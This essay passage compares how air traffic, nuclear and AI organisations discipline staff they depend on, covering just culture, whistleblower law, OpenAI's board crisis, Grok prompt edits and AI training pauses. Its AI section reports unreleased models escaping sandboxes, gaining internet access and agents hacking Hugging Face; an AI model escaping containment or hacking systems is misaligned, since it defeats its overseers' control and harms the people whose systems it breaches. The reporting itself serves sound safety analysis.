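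Mass dismissal was not necessarily the best choice. W. J. Usery, a former labour secretary, suggested that three former labour secretaries should mediate, but the government refused. Hurd and Kriesky thought the government should have tried something less drastic, and the years of overtime that followed give their view some support. But a settlement might have taught controllers that illegal strikes work, which would have made the next one harder to resist.

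### The shortage in 2025 and 2026

The United States is still short of air traffic controllers. In April 2026 it had about 11,000 who were fully certified and another 4,000 in training (FAA, 2026). In May the FAA cut the number it says it needs from 14,633 to 12,563 (Cooper, 2026). This change alone reduced the shortage from about 3,600 to about 1,600. The FAA based the new target on a review by the National Academy of Sciences' Transportation Research Board, and says that better scheduling will make up the difference.

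The FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains*). But a new controller can need more than two years to certify fully, and the agency lost 400 to 500 trainees during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. It can hire only US citizens, while other countries recruit controllers from abroad (John, 2026, *One of the highest-stress occupations*).

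The FAA depends on the controllers it has. Reuters' *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026) describes mandatory overtime, six-day weeks and payments of 20% of base salary for each year that retirement-eligible controllers stay on. Scripps News' *FAA chief predicts fewer air traffic control delays this summer* attributes the controller shortage to funding lapses in the 2010s and disrupted training during the pandemic, and reports that the FAA still reduces take-offs and landings when it has too few controllers.

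None of these accounts links the shortage to weaker discipline, but they are mostly about hiring and delays, so they might well leave out cases where a manager overlooks misconduct because nobody else can cover the controller's shifts. A better test would compare how often managers suspend controllers for similar misconduct at well-staffed and understaffed facilities.

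## Whether stronger discipline makes work safer

If Pellerin had grounded Holland in March 1994, four officers would almost certainly have survived that June. Discipline would have worked because the danger came from one pilot, and others could fly within the limits. In many workplaces, though, punishing people leaves the danger in place or makes it harder to see. A manager's power to dismiss staff easily for breaking safety rules can also be used against those who complain about safety.

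### What punishment does to reporting

Threats of punishment can discourage people from silencing alarms, but they do much less to stop anyone from misreading a dial. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors rather than from making them. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling the cockpit voice recorders on their own flights soon after prosecutors obtained the recorder from an airliner that crashed in 1995.

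Both examples involve criminal courts, which are much more frightening than a written warning, so ordinary workplace discipline may have a smaller effect. But even a small effect could matter. Suppose a plant's staff notice 200 hazards a year and report 80% of them, and the plant fixes every reported hazard. If each of the 40 unreported hazards has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, together they create about a 4% annual risk of an accident. Dismissing an operator who adds one percentage point to that risk would not reduce the total if it also cut reporting to 75%. If reporting halved to 40%, the risk from unreported hazards would rise to about 11%.

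A dismissal might also increase reporting. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) writes that front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and lose faith in discipline when they see those people go unpunished. This fits Fairchild, where some crew members saw no point in complaining about displays that their commanders had watched. Reason adds that a justified dismissal protects the offender's colleagues, who are often the people he is most likely to hurt.

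Reason also warns that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and causes resentment. The NRC fined Peach Bottom's operators in August 1988 for conduct that had ended by March 1987. Removing someone from dangerous work still protects people even if that person learns nothing from it.

### The substitution test

James Reason thought that a just culture needs agreed principles for separating acceptable from unacceptable conduct. In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some highly skilled jobs, a single failure to meet the required standard is enough to justify dismissal. Reason objected that everyone makes errors, so this rule would eventually justify sacking every pilot and control room operator.

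He proposes instead asking several questions about each unsafe act. Did the person intend the action, and the harm? Had they taken drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and if so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Traficom, Finland's transport agency, has a decision chart based on these questions.

If the answers do not settle the matter, Reason applies a substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The test is whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If so, blaming the individual is pointless. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

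Dekker gives the example of an anaesthetist who meant to give a patient a drug that reverses paralysis but picked up the wrong vial and gave more of the paralysing drug. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer, and both had yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient came to no harm. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake, so under the test he was not to blame. If the hospital had dismissed him, his successor would have faced the same risk. Moving one of the vials would have protected patients whichever anaesthetist treated them.

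Holland's flight over the ridge near Yakima was a deliberate violation. Nothing suggests that the minimum height was unclear or impossible to follow. We hardly need to imagine what another pilot would have done in his place, because Jones was sitting beside him, could see the same ridge and chose to climb.

Someone who fails the substitution test may still not deserve punishment. Reason's example is a technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in Britain. A properly trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately. He was hardworking and keen to do the job well, and dismissing him would have punished him for his employer's failure to train him.

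The substitution test is least helpful when a whole group breaks a rule, because the answer depends on where the imagined substitute comes from. Inattention was so common at Peach Bottom that a colleague from the same plant would probably have done the same. An operator from a better plant might have stayed awake, at least for his first few months. The test could also excuse a violation merely because enough people had joined in, which would be perverse. Reason mostly avoids this problem by asking about deliberate violations before applying the test. Under his scheme, knowingly breaking a workable rule is possibly reckless, however many colleagues do it.

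James Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless. The figure is an estimate from experience, but if it is roughly right, a manager who punished every unsafe act would usually be punishing someone who was not to blame.

### Who decides what was reckless

Dekker objects that Reason's questions look factual but depend on someone's judgement about, for example, whether a procedure was workable or an operator's training was deficient. Staff often have to adapt written rules to situations the rules did not foresee, and Dekker thinks that calling these adaptations "violations" assumes that the worker was wrong and the rule was right. For him, the important question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

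A British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand faced manslaughter charges after three of his patients died. Prosecutors treated the deaths as a crime. Others could have blamed a failure to check the skills of surgeons from abroad, or a badly run hospital, since the surgeon testified that he had only medical students to help him operate. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and only treating the deaths as a crime leads to prison.

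Key-person dependence makes this objection more serious. If an operator disables an alarm, a manager who cannot spare him has a reason to call it a maintenance problem, while a manager who has plenty of operators and has ignored three requests to repair the alarm has a reason to call him reckless. Either manager could fill in Reason's chart to support the conclusion they wanted.

Giving the decision to someone else does not fully solve this. Dekker notes that a regulator may want to blame an individual for a problem the regulator also overlooked, while a professional board may sacrifice a member to protect the profession. Within an organisation, he recommends involving the person's peers and giving incidents to a safety department outside the line of command.

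In an interview with Dekker on PSNet, an American patient safety website, the interviewer said that organisations still need to draw lines somewhere. Dekker accepts that people can make these judgements, and Reason also suggests using a "jury" of peers, so their views are closer than they first appear. But peers are not always impartial. At Peach Bottom they would have been judging conduct much like their own, so a panel would have needed people from other plants. Some cases are easy whoever judges them, and it is hard to imagine a competent panel of pilots approving of the flight over the ridge.

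Dekker's proposal to abolish penalties such as suspension after an incident is harder to accept. It makes sense for the anaesthetist, but someone like Holland may kill people while the panel is still meeting. A short suspension on full pay, with nothing on his record, would protect others without a finding of guilt. He might still find it humiliating, and some colleagues might report less as a result.

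### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

American aviation has a compromise that has lasted half a century. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA to run it, because people would report more freely to another agency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details from reports and sends each reporter a stamped receipt.

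The receipt matters if the FAA learns of a violation another way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency may still find a violation, but will not fine the person or suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years, and he must have sent his report within ten days of the violation or of when he should have known about it.

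| What the pilot did | Protection from a fine or suspension | Whether NASA passes on the report with names |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard an altitude and reported it three days later, with a clean record | Yes | No |
| Noticed the same mistake at once but reported it a month later | No | No |
| Made the same mistake two years after an earlier violation | No | No |
| Deliberately flew too low, without committing a crime | No | No |
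| Had an accident | No | Yes |

Air traffic controllers, who in the early 1980s could expect punishment for reporting errors, now have a separate programme.

The system clearly leads people to report. According to Reason, it received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. It had also issued some 1,700 alerts and notices about hazards such as faulty navigation aids and confusing procedures. But some pilots presumably file reports mainly to protect themselves, so the growth in reports does not show how many hazards would otherwise have remained unknown.

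The evidence that reporting prevents accidents is weaker. British Airways promised not to discipline staff who reported incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have acted as they did. Reason found that reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. However, the airline rated the risks itself, and there was no similar airline for comparison. Reason also cites a Swedish study in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in accidents. In a follow-up, workers learned to recognise critical incidents, and their injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

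The FAA got these reports without giving up its power to punish deliberate violations. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gains no immunity by reporting it, and a similar scheme at the plant would not protect the man who disables alarms. But the FAA decides which violations count as inadvertent, so Dekker's question about who draws the line applies here too.

### When employers punish the people who complain

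Dependence can also protect people who stand up for safety. A plant with only the five operators it needs cannot easily dismiss the one who keeps reporting a faulty pump. If it trains a sixth, it can credibly threaten to dismiss an operator who disables alarms, but also the one who reports the pump.

Some employers use their power to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, as happened in the 1990s at Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came to see the company's treatment of these employees as a safety problem in its own right, and required independent oversight of how it handled their concerns before the reactors could restart. Giving Millstone's managers more power over their staff would probably have made the station less safe.

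Being hard to replace would have given those employees only partial protection. A manager who needs an engineer at work can still deny him a promotion, give him the worst shifts or encourage his colleagues to shun him.

*Employee protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), the federal rule at 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies and their contractors to punish employees for raising safety concerns. An employee may tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or his employer about a possible violation, ask the NRC to act, or testify. He may also refuse to do something unlawful if he has told his employer why he thinks it is unlawful. The ban covers dismissal and changes to pay or working conditions. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate and compensate him. The NRC can fine the company or revoke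 its licence.

NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records a dispute about whether the rule protected someone who had complained only within the company. The NRC insisted that it did in a 1986 letter to Duke Power. Most people tell their manager first, and under the company's reading they would have been safer going straight to the regulator.

The rule does not protect someone who deliberately causes a violation without direction from his employer, so the man who disables alarms on his own initiative cannot use it to keep his job. This exclusion would not apply if his shift manager told him to disable them. A parallel rule in the eCFR, for plants with a newer kind of licence, has the same exclusion.

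An employee who has raised a concern can still lose his job for legitimate reasons. Without this exception, anyone expecting dismissal could protect himself by filing a complaint. But it also gives a vindictive manager a reason to look for a pretext. If she dismisses an engineer for late paperwork a month after he reported a faulty pump, an investigator should ask what happened to other engineers whose paperwork was late.

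### Telling dissent from a violation

An organisation that wants to punish violations without silencing critics can start by looking at what the person did. A dissenter openly refuses to do something or objects to it, and gives a safety reason that others can check. A violator does something the rules forbid, often in secret. Jones's refusal to fly with Holland was dissent, and Holland's low flying was a violation. The distinction holds however hard the person is to replace, and whether or not a dissenter turns out to be right.

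Suppose a specialist is the only person at a plant who can approve its emergency pumps after maintenance. The pumps must reach full flow within ten seconds, but in one of three tests a pump took fourteen, so she refuses to sign off the start-up. Her manager blames a faulty timer, and each day of delay costs $1 million.

Her refusal is dissent. She has given her reason, and the plant can check it by repeating the test with another timer. If the timer was faulty, her refusal has lost the company a day's output, but the company should not punish her, because punishment would tempt the next specialist to ignore a slow pump. If she keeps refusing after several good tests and offers no new reason, the company can ask a qualified outsider to decide. It can also question her technical judgement, as it would any other engineer's.

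The answer would be different if she had altered the test results to keep the plant shut, which would have been a violation even if she sincerely believed the pump was dangerous. It would also be different if she had offered to sign in return for a pay rise, because her objection would then have had little to do with the pump.

The federal rule may not cover everything she might reasonably refuse to do. It protects her if starting up with a slow pump would be unlawful. Her protection would be less clear if the pump met the legal limit but she still thought the start-up unwise. A company that wants to hear such objections therefore needs its own broader policy.

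The plant would benefit from a second specialist, who could check her work and cover for her when she is ill. But a manager with two specialists can take the form to whichever of them is more willing to sign. To prevent this, someone outside the plant's management should choose who reviews a refusal, and both opinions should go in the start-up record. If the reviewer disagrees with her refusal, the manager can start the reactor.

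## Whether AI companies can discipline the people they depend on

No law sets how many qualified people an AI company must have on shift. If OpenAI or Anthropic cannot spare someone, the reason is what that person knows or could do for a competitor, and a staff roster shows neither. The companies themselves describe the stakes as high. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

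### Who is hard to replace

Few people have experience of training frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a relatively small group whose work can determine how quickly a company's models improve. Their pay suggests that employers also consider them this important. Meta has reportedly offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

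Pay is imperfect evidence of the value of a person's work, because a company may hire someone partly to hurt the firm they leave. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had recruited a startup's founders partly to make it harder for the startup to raise money.

Figures on hiring and departures are more useful. Nolan reports the figures in the first two columns below, which come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. The last column shows the share of people hired over the previous two years who had stayed, using figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire reported in Fortune (2025).

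| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Recent recruits who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

At Anthropic's growth rate, a company with 100 researchers and engineers would have 252 a year later, at least 60% of whom would have joined within that year. The same calculation gives at least 49% for OpenAI and 21% for Google DeepMind. Companies that grow this fast must be good at putting newcomers to work, which should make most individuals easier to replace. But the few people who have been there longest probably hold any knowledge that nobody has written down.

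In June 2026 DeepMind lost John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for its protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Within a day it also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three well-known colleagues to launch a startup. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left. DeepMind is still hiring more people than it loses, and a laboratory that can survive these resignations could presumably survive dismissing one of the same people for misconduct.

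The resignations may still have hurt DeepMind. Of the people who left over the past year, 19.2% specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, and Zeki counts this as a net loss. But if DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 100 departures and lost only 19. The figures don't show whether the new specialists know as much as those who left.

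Companies do not publish how long training runs stalled after particular engineers left, which would be more informative than the evidence we have. The public evidence therefore supports only a weak version of the first premise. Some people are scarce and expensive, and a laboratory may slow down when they leave, but nobody has identified a person whose absence would stop its work.

### How quickly people move

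AI researchers take most of their skill with them when they leave a company, whereas a reactor operator's licence expires when the operator leaves the plant. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, changed employers faster than most. The startup is run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. OpenAI announced his return the day he left, in January 2026, along with that of two other members of the startup's founding team. The hiring had been in the works for several weeks, so he didn't have to look for a job. *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026) reports his second departure from OpenAI. His case is evidence only about mobility at the very top of the profession, and a junior engineer probably waits longer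 for an offer.

In some places, employers can delay such moves with non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from joining a rival for a set period. Fortune lists strict non-competes among the ways AI companies try to keep researchers. But section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes these agreements void for ordinary employees, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. An employee dismissed there can join a competitor immediately, as long as they take no trade secrets with them. By Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage condition, the threat of dismissal would therefore have little effect on them.

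An employee may be more afraid of losing money he has not yet received. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which normally become theirs over several years, so someone who leaves early can lose a large sum. But a rival that badly wants to hire him can make up the loss. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered researchers large share packages that they could turn into cash within months.

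Dismissing a researcher can also help an AI company's rivals, a problem that a power plant does not face. Suppose losing a researcher slows his employer by a month, and hiring him speeds up a rival by two weeks. If the employer dismisses him and the rival hires him, the employer loses six weeks relative to that rival. If it moves him to work where he cannot repeat the violation, it loses a month at most, provided that he doesn't resign. An AI company therefore has more reason than a power plant to find penalties that keep the offender employed.

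These figures do not measure how readily a company would hire someone it knew had bypassed a safety check. The company might refuse, but it would first have to find out, and former employers have little reason to tell it.

A regulator could solve part of this problem if AI researchers needed licences that it could revoke, but no American or EU law appears to require a personal licence for developing AI. The employer's own penalties are therefore usually the only ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a US law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. A reckless researcher could still work on the next model under that law.

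### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

The best-known case of AI staff overturning a removal occurred at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though not for breaking a safety rule. By the following Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign, and Fortune (2023) reported that people expected mass departures within days. A majority of the staff publicly backed Altman (Neowin, *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*). He was chief executive again less than a week after his dismissal.

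The board had the formal right to remove Altman, and it had an interim replacement, Murati, straight away. It depended on him mainly because other people threatened to leave with him. A manager who checks only whether she has a successor can miss this kind of dependence.

OpenAI's directors gave way before most of the staff who had threatened to leave had to decide whether to go. The air traffic controllers did walk out in 1981, and the FAA found it could run most flights without them. Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's staff would have left, or how long the company would have taken to recover. Some may have signed the letter because their colleagues had. Still, the directors had no equivalent of the 3,000 supervisors who filled in at the FAA, and the staff had jobs available elsewhere, so it was reasonable to take the threat seriously.

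According to a summary OpenAI later published, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". The argument about indispensable people assumes that both sides know about the dependence, but the directors learned of it only after they had removed Altman. If they had understood it beforehand, they might have left him in place, and outsiders would have had no case to discuss.

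According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The reviewers thought that the board had broad discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not publish the full review, so it is hard to judge how the reviewers reached these findings.

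Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she later alleged that after this Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board, which was already seriously discussing his dismissal. Her account links the dispute more closely to safety than the review does. But her main complaint is that the directors could not trust him, and a board may lose trust in a chief executive who has broken no safety procedure.

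The case therefore strongly suggests that staff can defeat the removal of their chief executive, but it is poor evidence that a company would tolerate safety violations to keep its staff. The employees were defending him against a board that had explained very little. They might have behaved differently if the board had published proof that he had bypassed a safety test.

At Anthropic, voting rights would protect the founders even if successors were ready. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the seven founders jointly own a single share that controls 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that any four of them can decide an ordinary issue. The prospectus also names Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business, but this is only weak evidence that the company depends on him, because the prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages.

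### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed its staff for changing the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. A company gives a chatbot these standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any user asks it a question. A few words there can alter its answers to millions of people.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

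Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, the company said that the change had violated internal policies and that someone had circumvented the existing review process. If that is right, the change was a violation in HSE's sense. The February change is harder to classify because Babuschkin did not say whether any rule required the employee to ask.

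xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, so that anyone could see a change, and to add checks that would stop employees from editing them without a review. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. They may have lost their jobs the same day, or nothing may have happened to them at all.

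Even if xAI kept these employees, dependence on them would not be the obvious reason. Editing a system prompt takes access rather than rare skill, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they were hard to replace. The second incident suggests that xAI's response to the first, whatever it was, had not made such changes difficult enough. An advantage of the new checks is that they work on a star researcher as well as on a newcomer, provided the star cannot bypass them.

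### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed specialists it might have found useful to keep. On 1 October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

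The dismissals followed a news story about the design of an unreleased OpenAI model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni says the company had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

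Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, scarce expertise did not protect the three researchers. Korbak was the technical contact for an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, carried out the investigation with another group, Redwood Research. Balesni and Korbak had also led an influential paper on monitoring how AI models reason. OpenAI dismissed all three at once, in the middle of a public argument about its safety record.

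The protection may be stronger for employees outside safety research. A product launch can usually go ahead if a safety researcher leaves, but losing the engineer who best understands the next training run might delay that run. It would help to know how OpenAI treats such an engineer when he discusses his work on Signal. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so there may well be such engineers to compare him with.

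The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. California generally allows employers to dismiss people without prior warnings, so OpenAI did not have to follow steps like those Acas sets out in Britain. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

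That is close to a just culture policy, but secrecy makes it hard for staff to rely on. A dismissal deters the conduct it punished only if colleagues know what that conduct was. If they have to guess, some will stop doing things OpenAI wants them to do, such as talking to approved outside evaluators. Korbak says this has already happened, though he is not a neutral witness.

These dismissals concerned information, as did OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. Published cases in which OpenAI punished someone for breaching a safety procedure, such as by skipping a required test, are hard to find. Their absence is weak evidence, since a company that keeps employment matters private would probably not announce them, and other companies may have cases of their own.

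### Staff who use their leverage for caution

Employees can also use their collective importance to ask for more safety. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the frontier companies.

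By that estimate, the letter had much less support than Altman had in 2023, when a majority of staff backed him. The signatories were also spread across several companies, and they asked the US government to act, which is a milder step than threatening to resign. In September, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development. It is unclear how much the letter contributed, because their endorsements came shortly after a widely shared warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

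A company would find it very difficult to dismiss a tenth of its staff for signing a letter but much easier to dismiss one signatory, so individuals need legal protection more than groups do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. An engineer who finds a danger outside her own job may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but developing a dangerous AI system is not necessarily unlawful.

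The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people within the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to a non-profit group such as METR. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, so the Act might not cover those communications even if his account is right. The nuclear rule has a similar gap, but a nuclear engineer can take her concern to a regulator with expertise in reactors.

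Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model and an employee knew that it had not, the law would probably protect her if she reported it. It would not protect her for reporting a danger that the company had described honestly to investors.

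Companies can also keep people quiet after they leave. OpenAI's exit agreements once required departing staff to accept secrecy and non-disparagement terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that in 2024 Altman apologised and promised to fix the paperwork. He said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat may still have worked, because few people would risk most of their savings to find out whether the company would carry it out.

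### Whether the companies will stop work

The argument about indispensable people assumes that an organisation will not stop or slow its work while it replaces them. AI companies seemed to fit this assumption until August 2026. Since then, the two leading companies have each slowed their work at least twice.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training of frontier models | Two weeks |
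| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November to January | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks, as planned |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have contained it. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its August measures in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

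In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is the most striking, because no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better security for the next model and better alignment, meaning closer agreement between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of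 a three-month lead. A month earlier, thezvi had read the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Such statements are evidently a poor guide to whether a company will stop.

But the pauses cost less than a shutdown like Peach Bottom's. A closed reactor sells no electricity, while an AI company that delays its next model can keep selling the current one. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month, and postponing a training run does not stop that income. Smaller-scale research also continued during the pauses. The company would lose revenue later if customers left for a rival with a newer model.

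All four pauses were also responses to dangerous or insecure systems, and none of the companies mentioned removing a person when explaining them. Still, a company that can accept a six-week delay to improve its security could accept a similar delay to remove an engineer who keeps bypassing that security. Its managers would find it hard to argue that they could not do without him. A pause is also a convenient time to remove someone, like a planned outage at a power plant. However, removing an engineer carries a risk that pausing a training run does not, because he could join a competitor.

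Anthropic also used the delay to reassign staff. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. This gives Anthropic more people who know both kinds of work, a reserve like the FAA's supervisors. It doesn't prove that any particular engineer is replaceable, since the company moved them when it had less of their usual work to do.

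### An analogy with withdrawing an AI system

An AI company may come to depend on its own AI systems as well as its staff. An AI system has no job to lose, so the comparison with staff is only an analogy, but withdrawing a system that misbehaves could also become expensive if the company relies on its work. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to prospectus figures in Mint. In the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

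These figures come from a company that was selling shares, and the amount of code is a poor measure of dependence. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR finding that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If so, withdrawing all of that help for 14 days would delay progress by about a week. That delay would matter in a close race, but it is far smaller than the 45-fold rise in code suggests.

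The companies have already accepted losses of this kind. In September, OpenAI paused both training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

In some ways an AI system is easier to remove than a reactor operator. The company can return to an older model the same day or retrain the one that misbehaved, and a rival cannot use it unless someone steals it. But a plant that dismisses one operator still has the others, while a company that withdraws a model loses every copy at once. Every copy is likely to share the same fault, and the older model that replaces them may have it too.

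## How organisations regain the ability to remove people

An organisation that cannot spare someone can rarely change that quickly, because training a successor takes too long. It therefore has to do most of the preparation before anyone misbehaves.

### Keeping enough people

Suppose a plant has 42 posts for licensed staff, as Peach Bottom planned after its shutdown. If 7% of them leave each year, it needs about 2.9 new operators a year. If one trainee in five fails, it must start training about 3.7 people a year, and if training takes two years, it has twice that number in training at any time:

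42 × 0.07 × 2 / 0.8 ≈ 7.4

The plant therefore needs eight trainees just to keep its number of qualified staff constant, and none of them can yet replace someone a manager wants to dismiss now. To be able to dismiss three people at once, she needs three extra qualified people, or 45 in all. If she does dismiss three, she has to start four extra trainees and wait two years to restore the reserve.

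Training an American reactor operator takes about 18 to 24 months. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023) gives combined turnover rates for licensed and unlicensed operators. The last column shows the same calculation for the plant with 42 posts.

| Operators leaving in a year | Where and when | Trainees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | All US plants, 2020 | 5 |
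| 5.2% | All US plants, 2021 | 6 |
| 7.0% | All US plants, 2022 | 8 |
| 10.4% | Companies without a fleet of plants, 2022 | 11 |

A plant that set the size of its training programme in 2020 would have been three trainees short by 2022. It might also have struggled to expand the programme, because 8.7% of training staff left in 2022. At the companies without a fleet, 17.3% left.

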